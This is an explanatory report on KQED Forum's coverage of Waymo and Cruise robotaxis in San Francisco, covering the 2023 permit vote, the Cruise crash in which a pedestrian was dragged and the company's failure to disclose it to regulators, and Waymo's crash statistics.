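# Alexis Madrigal's KQED Forum coverage of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco

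## Who is Alexis Madrigal, and which robotaxi segments did he host?

Alexis Madrigal is a journalist in Oakland, California, and one of the two hosts of Forum, the weekday call-in program of KQED, the San Francisco Bay Area's NPR station. Forum has covered robotaxis, or taxis with no human driver, several times since 2023. Waymo and Cruise brought them to San Francisco in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, still operates there. Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors announced the end of the service in December 2024, according to an interview with the city's former transit chief on Pocket.

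Madrigal hosted one of the six Forum segments listed below, the January 2026 hour on a blackout that stranded Waymos across the city. He probably hosted another in November 2025. The host of two earlier segments, from 2023 and 2024, is unknown, and the other two aired in his colleague Mina Kim's hour.

### Madrigal and Forum

On his website, Madrigal describes himself as a contributing writer at The Atlantic, where he co-founded The COVID Tracking Project. He was previously a staff writer at Wired and editor-in-chief of Fusion. His book *The Pacific Circuit* follows a revolution in logistics that began in Oakland and changed American cities, and his podcast *Containers* uses the city's port to tell the story of global trade. Much of this work concerns how a technology affects the place where it is introduced, a question robotaxis also raise in San Francisco.

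Forum airs weekdays from 9 to 11 a.m. KQED's podcast listing has Madrigal hosting the first hour and Kim the second, and the station releases each hour as an episode of about 55 minutes. The host introduces the subject and interviews the guests, and listeners can call, email or post on social media. In the blackout segment, Madrigal gave out the phone number shortly before the first break and asked whether the outage had changed anyone's mind about the electric utility or Waymo.

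The guests often have a stake in the matter. They have included Waymo's head of state policy, a Teamsters official and two San Francisco supervisors (members of the city's legislature), as well as reporters and academics. A Forum segment is therefore closer to a moderated debate than to an investigation, and guests' claims still need evidence to support them.

### The segments and their hosts

Only one of these segments has a transcript that confirms Madrigal as the host. KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* (2026) includes a partial, computer-generated transcript in which the host says "I'm Alexis Madrigal." The transcript stops at the first break, before any caller comes on.

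KQED's page for *Waymos* (2025), the segment on Waymo's move onto Bay Area highways, lists a 9 a.m. airtime but no host. The time suggests that Madrigal hosted it, though a colleague could have filled in. *Waymo's Growing Pains* (2026) carries Kim's byline and aired at 10 a.m., Kim's usual hour.

The earliest segment most likely aired in March 2023, in Kim's hour. Elkind, a climate-law specialist at UC Berkeley, announced on his website that he would be on Forum at 10 a.m. that day, and mentioned that Waymo had expanded to Los Angeles "last month." KQED's news desk dates Waymo's driverless testing in Los Angeles to February 2023.

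The hosts of two KQED segments, *Rise of the Robotaxis* and *The Good, Bad and Annoying as Autonomous Vehicle Services Expand*, remain unidentified. Neither segment's page lists an airdate or an hour. The first looks ahead to a state vote that took place in August 2023. KQED had released the second by June 26, 2024, the date of a saved copy of its podcast listing.

| Date | Segment | Hour | Guests | Host and evidence |
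| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probably March 2023 | *In Transit: Self-Driving Taxis and Trucks Take the Wheel* | 10 a.m. | Ethan Elkind; Christopher Beale, KQED; Trish Blinstrub, Teamsters Joint Council 7 | Probably Kim, from the hour in Elkind's notice |
| Summer 2023, before the August vote | *Rise of the Robotaxis* | Unknown | Annabel Chang, Waymo; Dan Chatman, UC Berkeley; Dylan Fabris, San Francisco Transit Riders; Kevin Truong, The San Francisco Standard | Unknown |
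| 2024, by June 26 | *The Good, Bad and Annoying as Autonomous Vehicle Services Expand* | Unknown | Bigad Shaban, NBC Bay Area; Steven Shladover, UC Berkeley; Philip Reinckens, Gatik | Unknown |
| November 13, 2025 | *Waymos – Both Popular and Polarizing – Expand to San Jose and Bay Area Highways* | 9 a.m. | Jackie Fielder, San Francisco supervisor; Billy Riggs, University of San Francisco; Rya Jetha, SF Standard | Probably Madrigal, from the hour |
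| January 7, 2026 | *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* | 9 a.m. | Joe Eskenazi, Mission Local; Jeffrey Tumlin, former city transportation director; Brad Templeton, formerly of Waymo; Bilal Mahmood, San Francisco supervisor | Madrigal, who gives his name in the transcript |
| June 5, 2026 | *Waymo's Growing Pains* | 10 a.m. | Yahya Abou-Ghazala, CNN; Rya Jetha, Business Insider | Kim, from the byline and the hour |

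The table lists no Forum segment about Cruise from October to December 2023, the months of the company's collapse, because searches found none. Ericka Cruz Guevarra hosted *After Cruise's Implosion, What's Next for Robotaxis?* on The Bay, a separate KQED local news podcast. Forum airs about ten hours a week, so the searches may have missed an hour on Cruise.

### What Madrigal had already reported

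Madrigal had more background in the subject than most radio hosts. In August 2017, The Atlantic published his article *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*. For the article, Waymo showed him its driving simulator, Carcraft, and Castle, a test site on a former air force base in California's Central Valley, both of which it had kept private. Slate's *Google Built a Fake City for Its Self-Driving Cars* (2017) retold his visit and credited him.

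The article explains how Waymo turned a car's trouble with a two-lane roundabout in Austin, Texas, into training material. The company built a similar roundabout at Castle, where employees staged difficult situations, such as cutting off a self-driving van at 45 miles per hour, while the van's sensors recorded them. Engineers then rebuilt the scene in Carcraft and varied it. They could generate 800 versions of a single four-way stop by changing when each car, cyclist and pedestrian arrived and how fast they moved. They looked for the versions in which the simulated car got stuck, rewrote the software and loaded it back into the real cars.

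Carcraft was already running 25,000 virtual cars at any time, which together covered 8 million miles a day. In 2016 Waymo logged 2.5 billion simulated miles, compared with a little over 3 million on public roads.

Madrigal also reported two limits of the method. The first was that most simulations skipped object recognition, because engineers told the software where each pedestrian was. The second was that other people's behavior was the hardest thing to simulate. This problem came up again on Forum in January 2026, when Templeton suggested that human drivers behaving oddly at dark traffic signals had confused the Waymos.

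His next articles covered the move from testing to business. In March 2018 Waymo announced an order for 20,000 electric Jaguars, and Madrigal's report, which Route Fifty (2018) also ran, treated the timetable as more important than the order. Waymo expected to provide as many as a million trips a day by 2020. CREtech (2018) quotes Madrigal as saying that getting even halfway there would mean "an entirely new phase in robotics and technology." The timetable was far too optimistic, at least for San Francisco, where Waymo didn't open its rides to everyone until the summer of 2024.

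In December 2018 he went to Chandler, Arizona, for the public launch of the Waymo One taxi service. *Finally, the Self-Driving Car*, the resulting article in Nextgov, opens by calling the launch "the end of the beginning." It also notes that local preparations were modest. The main change Chandler's planning commission considered was letting developers build 10 percent less parking if they added pickup and drop-off areas.

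### Seven arguments against driverless optimism

The same month, Madrigal collected skeptics' arguments in *7 Arguments Against the Autonomous-Vehicle Utopia* (2018). The arguments come from the people he cites, and he answers some of them himself. Events in San Francisco later tested five of the seven in some way, all except those about hacking and computer-assisted driving.

1. **The cars won't work until they are as smart as people.** The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that streets produce too many "edge cases," or unusual situations, for software that falls short of human intelligence. San Francisco's answer is mixed. Waymo carries paying passengers every day without human-level software. But the cars still need remote assistance, meaning company staff who answer when the software is unsure what to do, and by Templeton's account the December 2025 blackout produced more requests than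 the staff could handle.

2. **Hackers will stop them.** Tim Mackey, a specialist in the security of self-driving cars, expected a "seminal event" that would halt the whole industry. Madrigal's reply was that years of data breaches had hardly slowed the consumer internet, though he granted that cars pose a greater physical danger. The big stoppages in San Francisco had other causes: a regulator's order in 2023 and a power failure in 2025.

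3. **They won't work as a taxi service.** George Hotz, who was building a driving device of his own, asked what a robot ride was if not "a worse Uber." Plenty of riders disagreed. KALW's *How will Waymo's Bay Area expansion change the world?* (2024) reported more than 500,000 downloads of Waymo's app by August 2024. The argument was also about money, however, since the sensors are expensive, and downloads say nothing about profit.

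4. **Nobody can prove they are safe.** Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that safety is about the one child the software might miss and not the 99 it avoids. There is now outside research on Waymo's record. KVPR (2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had examined its crashes per mile that summer, and had left out other companies because none had published the necessary data. A crash rate is an average, though, and Koopman was worried about the rare failure that an average can hide.

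5. **They will work, but not soon.** Bryan Salesky, who ran the self-driving company Argo AI, warned in 2017 against expecting driverless cars all over city streets within a few years. This one held up well. San Francisco had to wait until August 2023 for the state to approve paid driverless service across the city at all hours.

6. **Most people will get computer-assisted driving instead.** Many carmakers planned to add automation to private cars bit by bit. Chris Urmson of the self-driving company Aurora thought this dangerous, because the hard part is handing control back to a person. Robotaxis cannot settle what private buyers will choose. It is suggestive, all the same, that General Motors pursued both routes and gave up on the taxis.

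7. **They will make traffic and emissions worse.** Dan Sperling of UC Davis expected more vehicles, more driving and a slow shift to electric cars if the market decided. Mission Local (2023) found experts divided on congestion in San Francisco, with Riggs saying there was "no parallel" from which to predict. The emissions argument fits the city less well. Its worst case involved privately owned gasoline cars and suburban sprawl, whereas Waymo's Jaguars are electric and shared.

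### Who decides in California

Koopman wanted new global standards, like those in aviation, before driverless cars went into wide use, but California relied on permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether companies may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a robotaxi company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV approved commercial robotaxis in September 2021, and the CPUC voted 3 to 1 in August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2023). Both agencies can also withdraw permission, and *California Grounds Cruise Autonomous Fleet* (Ionescu, 2023) reported that they did so to Cruise that October. San Francisco can neither grant nor withdraw these permits, so when its officials judged the cars unready for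 the whole city, they had to ask the state for a delay (Ionescu, 2023, *San Francisco Officials Want to Put the Brakes on Self-Driving Taxis*). The city does write traffic rules for its own streets, but these gave it less control than they seemed to. In April 2025 Mayor Daniel Lurie announced that Waymo would start driving on Market Street, which had been closed to private cars for five years. KQED pointed out that the city's rules already allowed Waymo on much of the street, because its cars count as commercial vehicles, and that the company had stayed away by choice. By November 2025 a San Francisco supervisor was calling for counties to have the right to decide whether robotaxis may use their roads.

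## What was at stake in the 2023 permit vote, and what did the Cruise crash change?

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides everywhere in San Francisco at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars. Both companies already ran driverless cars all over the city, so the vote was mostly about money and scale. Less than eight weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise did not point out the dragging when it briefed state and federal regulators, and by the end of October it had lost its California permits, while Waymo kept its own.

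### The hour before the vote

When KQED announced *Rise of the Robotaxis*, it said some local officials thought the technology wasn't ready, pointing to cars that had stopped in the road and blocked traffic or emergency crews. It said other critics thought the whole idea of self-driving was flawed. KQED's page for the segment has no transcript, so the guests' positions have to come from other sources.

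Dan Chatman, who chaired Berkeley's city planning department, told KQED's news desk in a separate report that the spread of robotaxis was inevitable, and not only in California. Annabel Chang ran state policy for Waymo. Chang's own words are not on file, but the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which granted Waymo's permit, summarizes the company's January 2023 reply to the city. Waymo argued that it met the requirements, that the city was reopening questions the commission had already settled, and that cities could handle traffic problems through ordinary enforcement.

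The enforcement argument was weaker than it sounds. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the companion document on Cruise, Cruise also made the argument and specified that local officials could cite its cars for non-moving violations. Those citations would not cover driving over a fire hose, because the car is moving when it does that.

Searches found no record of what Dylan Fabris of San Francisco Transit Riders or Kevin Truong of The San Francisco Standard said that summer. Transit riders had a concrete grievance, because the city had documented Cruise cars blocking buses and light rail vehicles. The city worried that paid service at rush hour would delay many more people.

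### What the commission approved

A CPUC (2023) press release lists what each company could already do in San Francisco. Only the last row of the table changed.

| Type of ride | Cruise before the vote | Waymo before the vote | Both after the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid, with a safety driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
| Free, with no driver | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour | Whole city, any hour |
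| Paid, with no driver | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed | Whole city, any hour |

Free rides don't pay for a large fleet, so permission to charge fares in practice allowed the companies to grow. Transport Topics reported that Waymo had a waiting list of more than 100,000 people, so there was demand for more rides.

The city wanted to delay the expansion. In its protest against Cruise, it cited 92 unplanned stops reported through 911 calls between late May and December 2022, a "large majority" of them by Cruise cars. The city conceded that most of the incidents it documented did not involve Waymo, but said it couldn't tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less. By August 7, 2023, the fire department had counted 55 cases of driverless cars running over hoses, entering emergency scenes or otherwise getting in its way. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission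 that crews couldn't mind a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw," California Globe reported.

The city asked for performance measures that the public could review for 30 days before any expansion. It also wanted fleets to grow only in fixed steps, with no driverless service downtown or at peak hours.

The commission agreed that such incidents were hazards but approved the permits, largely for legal reasons. Its 2020 rules required a company to hold a DMV permit and submit a complete, reasonable plan for protecting passengers. They set no standard for how well the cars had to drive, so even repeatedly blocking fire engines was not a reason to refuse a permit. The DMV, which judges technical safety, had already cleared Cruise for the whole city at all hours, and the commission declined to narrow that area or cap the fleet.

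The CPUC also found the city's evidence too limited, calling the incident reports "anecdotes." It rejected a city analysis in which Cruise's injury crash rate appeared much higher than the average human driver's, because the analysis covered only six months and an estimated 790,000 miles. Cruise had reported five collisions under its existing permit for paid driverless rides, none with injuries.

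The commission faulted the city for lacking data that the companies held and that the commission had not made them publish. The city relied on 911 calls because, as its transportation director Jeffrey Tumlin told KQED, the companies had "mostly denied" its requests for performance data. The companies filed quarterly reports with the commission, but the public could see only redacted versions, and the city complained that nobody had to report unplanned stops. The commission did promise to work on new reporting rules.

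Commissioner John Reynolds said in the CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers, but added that he believed in the technology's potential. He had sat out earlier votes because he was once Cruise's general counsel, but he took part in this one, citing "the passage of time," according to The Verge.

Genevieve Shiroma cast the only vote against. The case for waiting, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported it, was that the companies should first explain why their software had trouble at emergency scenes and how they would fix it, and that firms with such wealthy owners could afford the time. Commissioner Darcie Houck pointed out that the commission could still limit the fleets or revoke the permits if incidents continued.

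They continued the next day, when ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood and caused a traffic jam. The city asked the commission to suspend both approvals, claiming "serious harm," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a law firm's summary. The city later challenged the Waymo permit in court. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo's San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court's Safety Nod* (2025) reported that three appeal judges upheld the permit on January 14, 2025, and rejected the city's crash figures as an extrapolation from limited data. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, another law firm's note, says the central holding was that Waymo's application satisfied the commission's existing rules. The city's deeper complaint was that those rules were inadequate, and the judgment doesn't make them stricter.

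### The crash of October 2, 2023

The most detailed account of the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's driving.

At about 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. When the light turned green, both set off. A pedestrian walked into the far crosswalk against the signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Exponent timed the later events starting from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

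| Seconds from impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car is doing about 18 mph in the next lane. |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan, which has carried her on its hood and roof. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
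| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second. |
| +1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| +5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault, and the car begins an immediate stop. |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on. |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered that driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her from under the Cruise car, and she survived with serious injuries.

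Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, since people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems right, but the case that the software could not have avoided her is weaker. Exponent wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her. Yet by its own calculation, the Cruise car could have stopped in time by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan struck her more than two seconds earlier than that. The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. It did not account for what such a collision might throw into the Cruise car's lane, which Exponent counted as a contributing factor.

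The dragging is much harder to excuse. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and chose its response accordingly. To locate the pedestrian, it used the objects it had been tracking just before contact. By then, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, detected only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

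A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. Pulling over is meant to reach a minimal-risk condition, the safest state available to a vehicle that can't continue its trip, and is reasonable when nobody is under the car. This car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped and searched for a better one.

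A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped dragging her because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor, according to the engineer Dan Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's report. The car could otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet. Madrigal touched on sensing beneath the car in the January 2026 Forum hour.

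Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car after the collision, but the investigation never established exactly what they saw, according to Fortune (2024). In Cruise's own interviews, one operator described bumps that "you could see and hear," and another remembered the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise's December layoffs. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

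### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise blamed the Nissan in its first press statement, at 12:53 a.m. on October 3, and did not mention the dragging. Employees said they didn't yet know about it, but at 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in an internal chat that the car had driven on after the impact. At 6:28 a.m. a 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, appeared in the same chat. Shortly afterward the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the head of communications discussed whether to correct the statement or give the media the full video, and decided to do neither.

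More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that day. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself." Wood played it from a home computer with a poor internet connection, and the picture froze or went blank at important moments. He showed it first to the mayor's office, then to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and then to the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in any of the three meetings.

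At the fourth briefing, that afternoon, the video played properly for the city's transportation agency, police and fire department. Cruise again didn't mention the dragging, but the officials saw it and asked about it. So the video could inform officials when it played properly and they watched closely. That does little for Cruise's defense, because one sentence about the dragging would have informed them in every meeting.

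Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its one-day and ten-day reports to the agency both left out the dragging. A paralegal filed the ten-day report, and nobody had told them to add it.

Cruise and the DMV still disagree about what the DMV saw. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the meeting said they had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel thought the evidence favored the employees, though no forensic record could prove it. It called the argument "beside the point" because Cruise had not verbally told the DMV about the dragging. A Cruise employee who attended the meeting said something like "we dodged a bullet" afterwards, according to one second-hand account.

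Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. This verdict should be treated with caution because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) also noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

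Luu thought Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been, and saw a clash between the habits of tech and those of safety-critical industries. That clash may well explain Cruise's conduct, but the company was operating two-ton cars on public streets under a state permit that depended on the DMV knowing how they behaved.

### How Cruise lost its business

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Under the rules restated in the August resolution, the DMV's suspension automatically suspended Cruise's CPUC authorization. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

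Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars on November 2 to fix the driving failure. The disclosure failure was harder to repair, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound." Vogt resigned, nine executives left, and in December Cruise laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

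Cruise's fines were small for a company of its size, and all concerned disclosure. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million penalty over its omissions and had offered $75,000. It settled with the CPUC in June for $112,500. In September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's milder finding from the start of the year.

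General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of scaling it up and growing competition. It did not cite the crash. But by then Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless service in San Francisco while Waymo expanded there, so the crash surely made both problems worse.

### Forum looks back in 2024

*The Good, Bad and Annoying as Autonomous Vehicle Services Expand* aired almost a year after the vote, before GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis. KQED asked where the industry stood after "a wave of driverless hype, and criticism." Waymo's policy chief had been on the 2023 panel. This time Forum invited Bigad Shaban, an investigative reporter at NBC Bay Area who was tracking the cars' data and blind spots, and Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had studied automated driving for half a century. The industry's representative was Philip Reinckens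 of Gatik, which automates delivery trucks and did not run robotaxis.

KQED's page has no transcript of this hour either, so the guests' opinions of Cruise are unknown. The introduction covers the affair only briefly, stating that "deep safety concerns" led GM to suspend Cruise's driverless operations. It doesn't mention the DMV, which had acted first, or the briefings in which Cruise left out the dragging.

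## Are robotaxis safer than human drivers, and do San Franciscans want them?

Waymo's own figures and an independent study both show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers, though the two sources give very different numbers for San Francisco. The cars haven't yet driven enough miles to establish whether the same is true of deaths. KQED cited a poll that put local support for the cars at 67 percent. When Forum returned to robotaxis on November 13, 2025, a supervisor had just raised the separate question of who should decide where the cars drive.

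### The November 2025 hour

That week Waymo extended its service to San Jose and Bay Area highways, and KQED promised a discussion with people for and against the expansion. The guests were Supervisor Jackie Fielder, the reporter Rya Jetha and Billy Riggs, who studies transportation innovation. The episode has no transcript, but Fielder had argued her position at a press conference nine days earlier, and Riggs explained his in an interview the following May.

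Fielder's objections were mostly about power. KQED (2025) reported that she accused Waymo and Alphabet of treating "our communities as laboratories" and said politicians in Sacramento had decided the matter behind closed doors. She also worried about dependence on cars and about companies drawing riders and resources away from public transit. A low crash rate doesn't resolve these objections, since even a perfectly safe robotaxi can delay a bus.

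Riggs argued that society tolerates the deaths human drivers cause while holding self-driving cars to an impossible standard, according to California Sun's *Professor William Riggs on why we fear Waymos more than bad drivers* (2026). This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to Fielder, who was asking who gets to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks.

The 67 percent figure is hard to interpret. KQED attributed it to "a new poll" without naming the pollster or giving the sample or the wording of the question. The wording matters because someone can enjoy riding in a Waymo and still want a county vote. KQED also gave no earlier result, so the figure can't show whether support was growing.

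Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* collected opinions in May 2026 from readers who chose to write in, so it can't measure support either, but it does show what people notice. One rider expected a panic attack on the highway to Daly City but felt safe. A cyclist reported narrowly avoiding a Waymo on the way to Golden Gate Park, and a dog walker watched one hold up traffic for a whole light cycle because of a floating plastic bag.

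### KitKat and county control

In October 2025, a Waymo struck and killed KitKat, a cat that lived at Randa's Market in the Mission District and that locals called the "Mayor of 16th Street." On November 4, Fielder stood outside the market and called on the state to let county voters decide whether robotaxis could operate locally. The market's owner, Mike Zeidan, said he would vote for more sensors underneath the cars: "That could have been a child in front." Two years earlier, Cruise's software had failed to recognize a woman trapped under one of its cars.

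The state had already considered local control in 2024, when Senator Dave Cortese proposed SB 915, a bill to let cities regulate robotaxis. Critics said it would create a patchwork of conflicting rules, and lawmakers withdrew it after an Assembly committee tried to remove its main provisions. Fielder thought counties would solve the problem, because California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties. That would mean fewer sets of rules, but a ride from San Francisco to San Jose, which Waymo was about to offer, would still pass through three counties.

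It is unclear how far the proposal got. KQED reported on November 4 that Fielder was due to introduce a resolution that day. Four months later, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) said she had "yet to introduce a resolution that could drive that process forward." Either she held back the first resolution or KQED was referring to a stronger one. A city resolution could only ask the state to act.

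### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash data on its online safety hub. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, 82.4 million of them in the Bay Area. The company counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It compares that count with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable roads.

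To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide police-reported crashes by miles driven, using only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. They give more weight to the areas where Waymos drive most, since dense neighborhoods have more crashes. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of such crashes are never reported to the police.

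| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% range | Reduction in San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% | 90% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% | 84% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% | 94% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The ranges are rough and understate the uncertainty, because they allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. The serious-injury result is based on only three crashes, but even the low end of its range is a large improvement.

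Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The newsletter found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might share the blame. In that case, a Waymo struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school during drop-off in January 2026. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact. The company also wrote the crash reports used in the review, so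 the accounts of fault are largely its own.

The hub's methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers and their co-authors in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One of them, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo's summary, found 92 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The current figures, from almost five times the mileage, are 93 and 96 percent, so the earlier results were probably not due to luck.

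### Objections to the comparison

Even with peer review, Waymo's studies of its own safety raise a concern about bias, which a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) addresses best. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers took the reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

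The study uses mileage data from Waymo, so it is not wholly independent of the company. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the federal reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes, compared with the 90 percent reduction on Waymo's hub. IIHS counted every crash worth reporting to the police, including those that only damaged property, while Waymo's figure covers injuries. The advantage in San Francisco is therefore probably bigger for injuries than for property damage. IIHS's data also stop in 2024, and the city's share of 64 crashes is a small sample. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the low figure.

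Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes accounts for only a small part of its measured safety advantage. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82 to 74 percent. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons use no correction and show reductions at least as large.

The choice of human drivers is a more serious problem, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, reported for NPR that many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professional drivers, or at least with drivers on good behavior. Waymo replies that no public data show how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It also points to an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymos, over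 25 million miles, had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. So newer cars don't explain the gap, but the study doesn't show how Waymo would compare with a sober and attentive driver.

The hub adjusts for where Waymos drive but not for when, and human crash rates are higher late at night. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have worked on benchmarks that account for time of day. Waymos also sometimes travel empty, so they have no occupants who could be injured. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar amount.

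Crash rates also don't count problems that involve no collision. Waymos have blocked emergency vehicles, including an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and many stalled during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout. Domonoske's Waymo stopped in the middle of a Los Angeles intersection for about four minutes while construction workers tried to get a truck past. She called such errors "weirder" than human ones, a point Madrigal had also made on Forum.

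Waymo says its figures cover the danger of stopping in the road because they include any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. They leave out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, since police data on human drivers leave those out too. One such crash happened in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's figures would also exclude this crash because it happened on a freeway.

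Some critics doubt that crash rates are the right focus. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if robotaxis prove safer. Streetsblog preferred investment in public transit, and cited a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. These objections don't undermine the injury figures, but they weaken the argument that robotaxis are good for the city because they are safer per mile.

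### Why the death count settles little

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful one. A rough calculation bears this out. US roads kill roughly 40,000 people a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, which comes to 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce:

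271.3 million miles × 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 3.4 deaths

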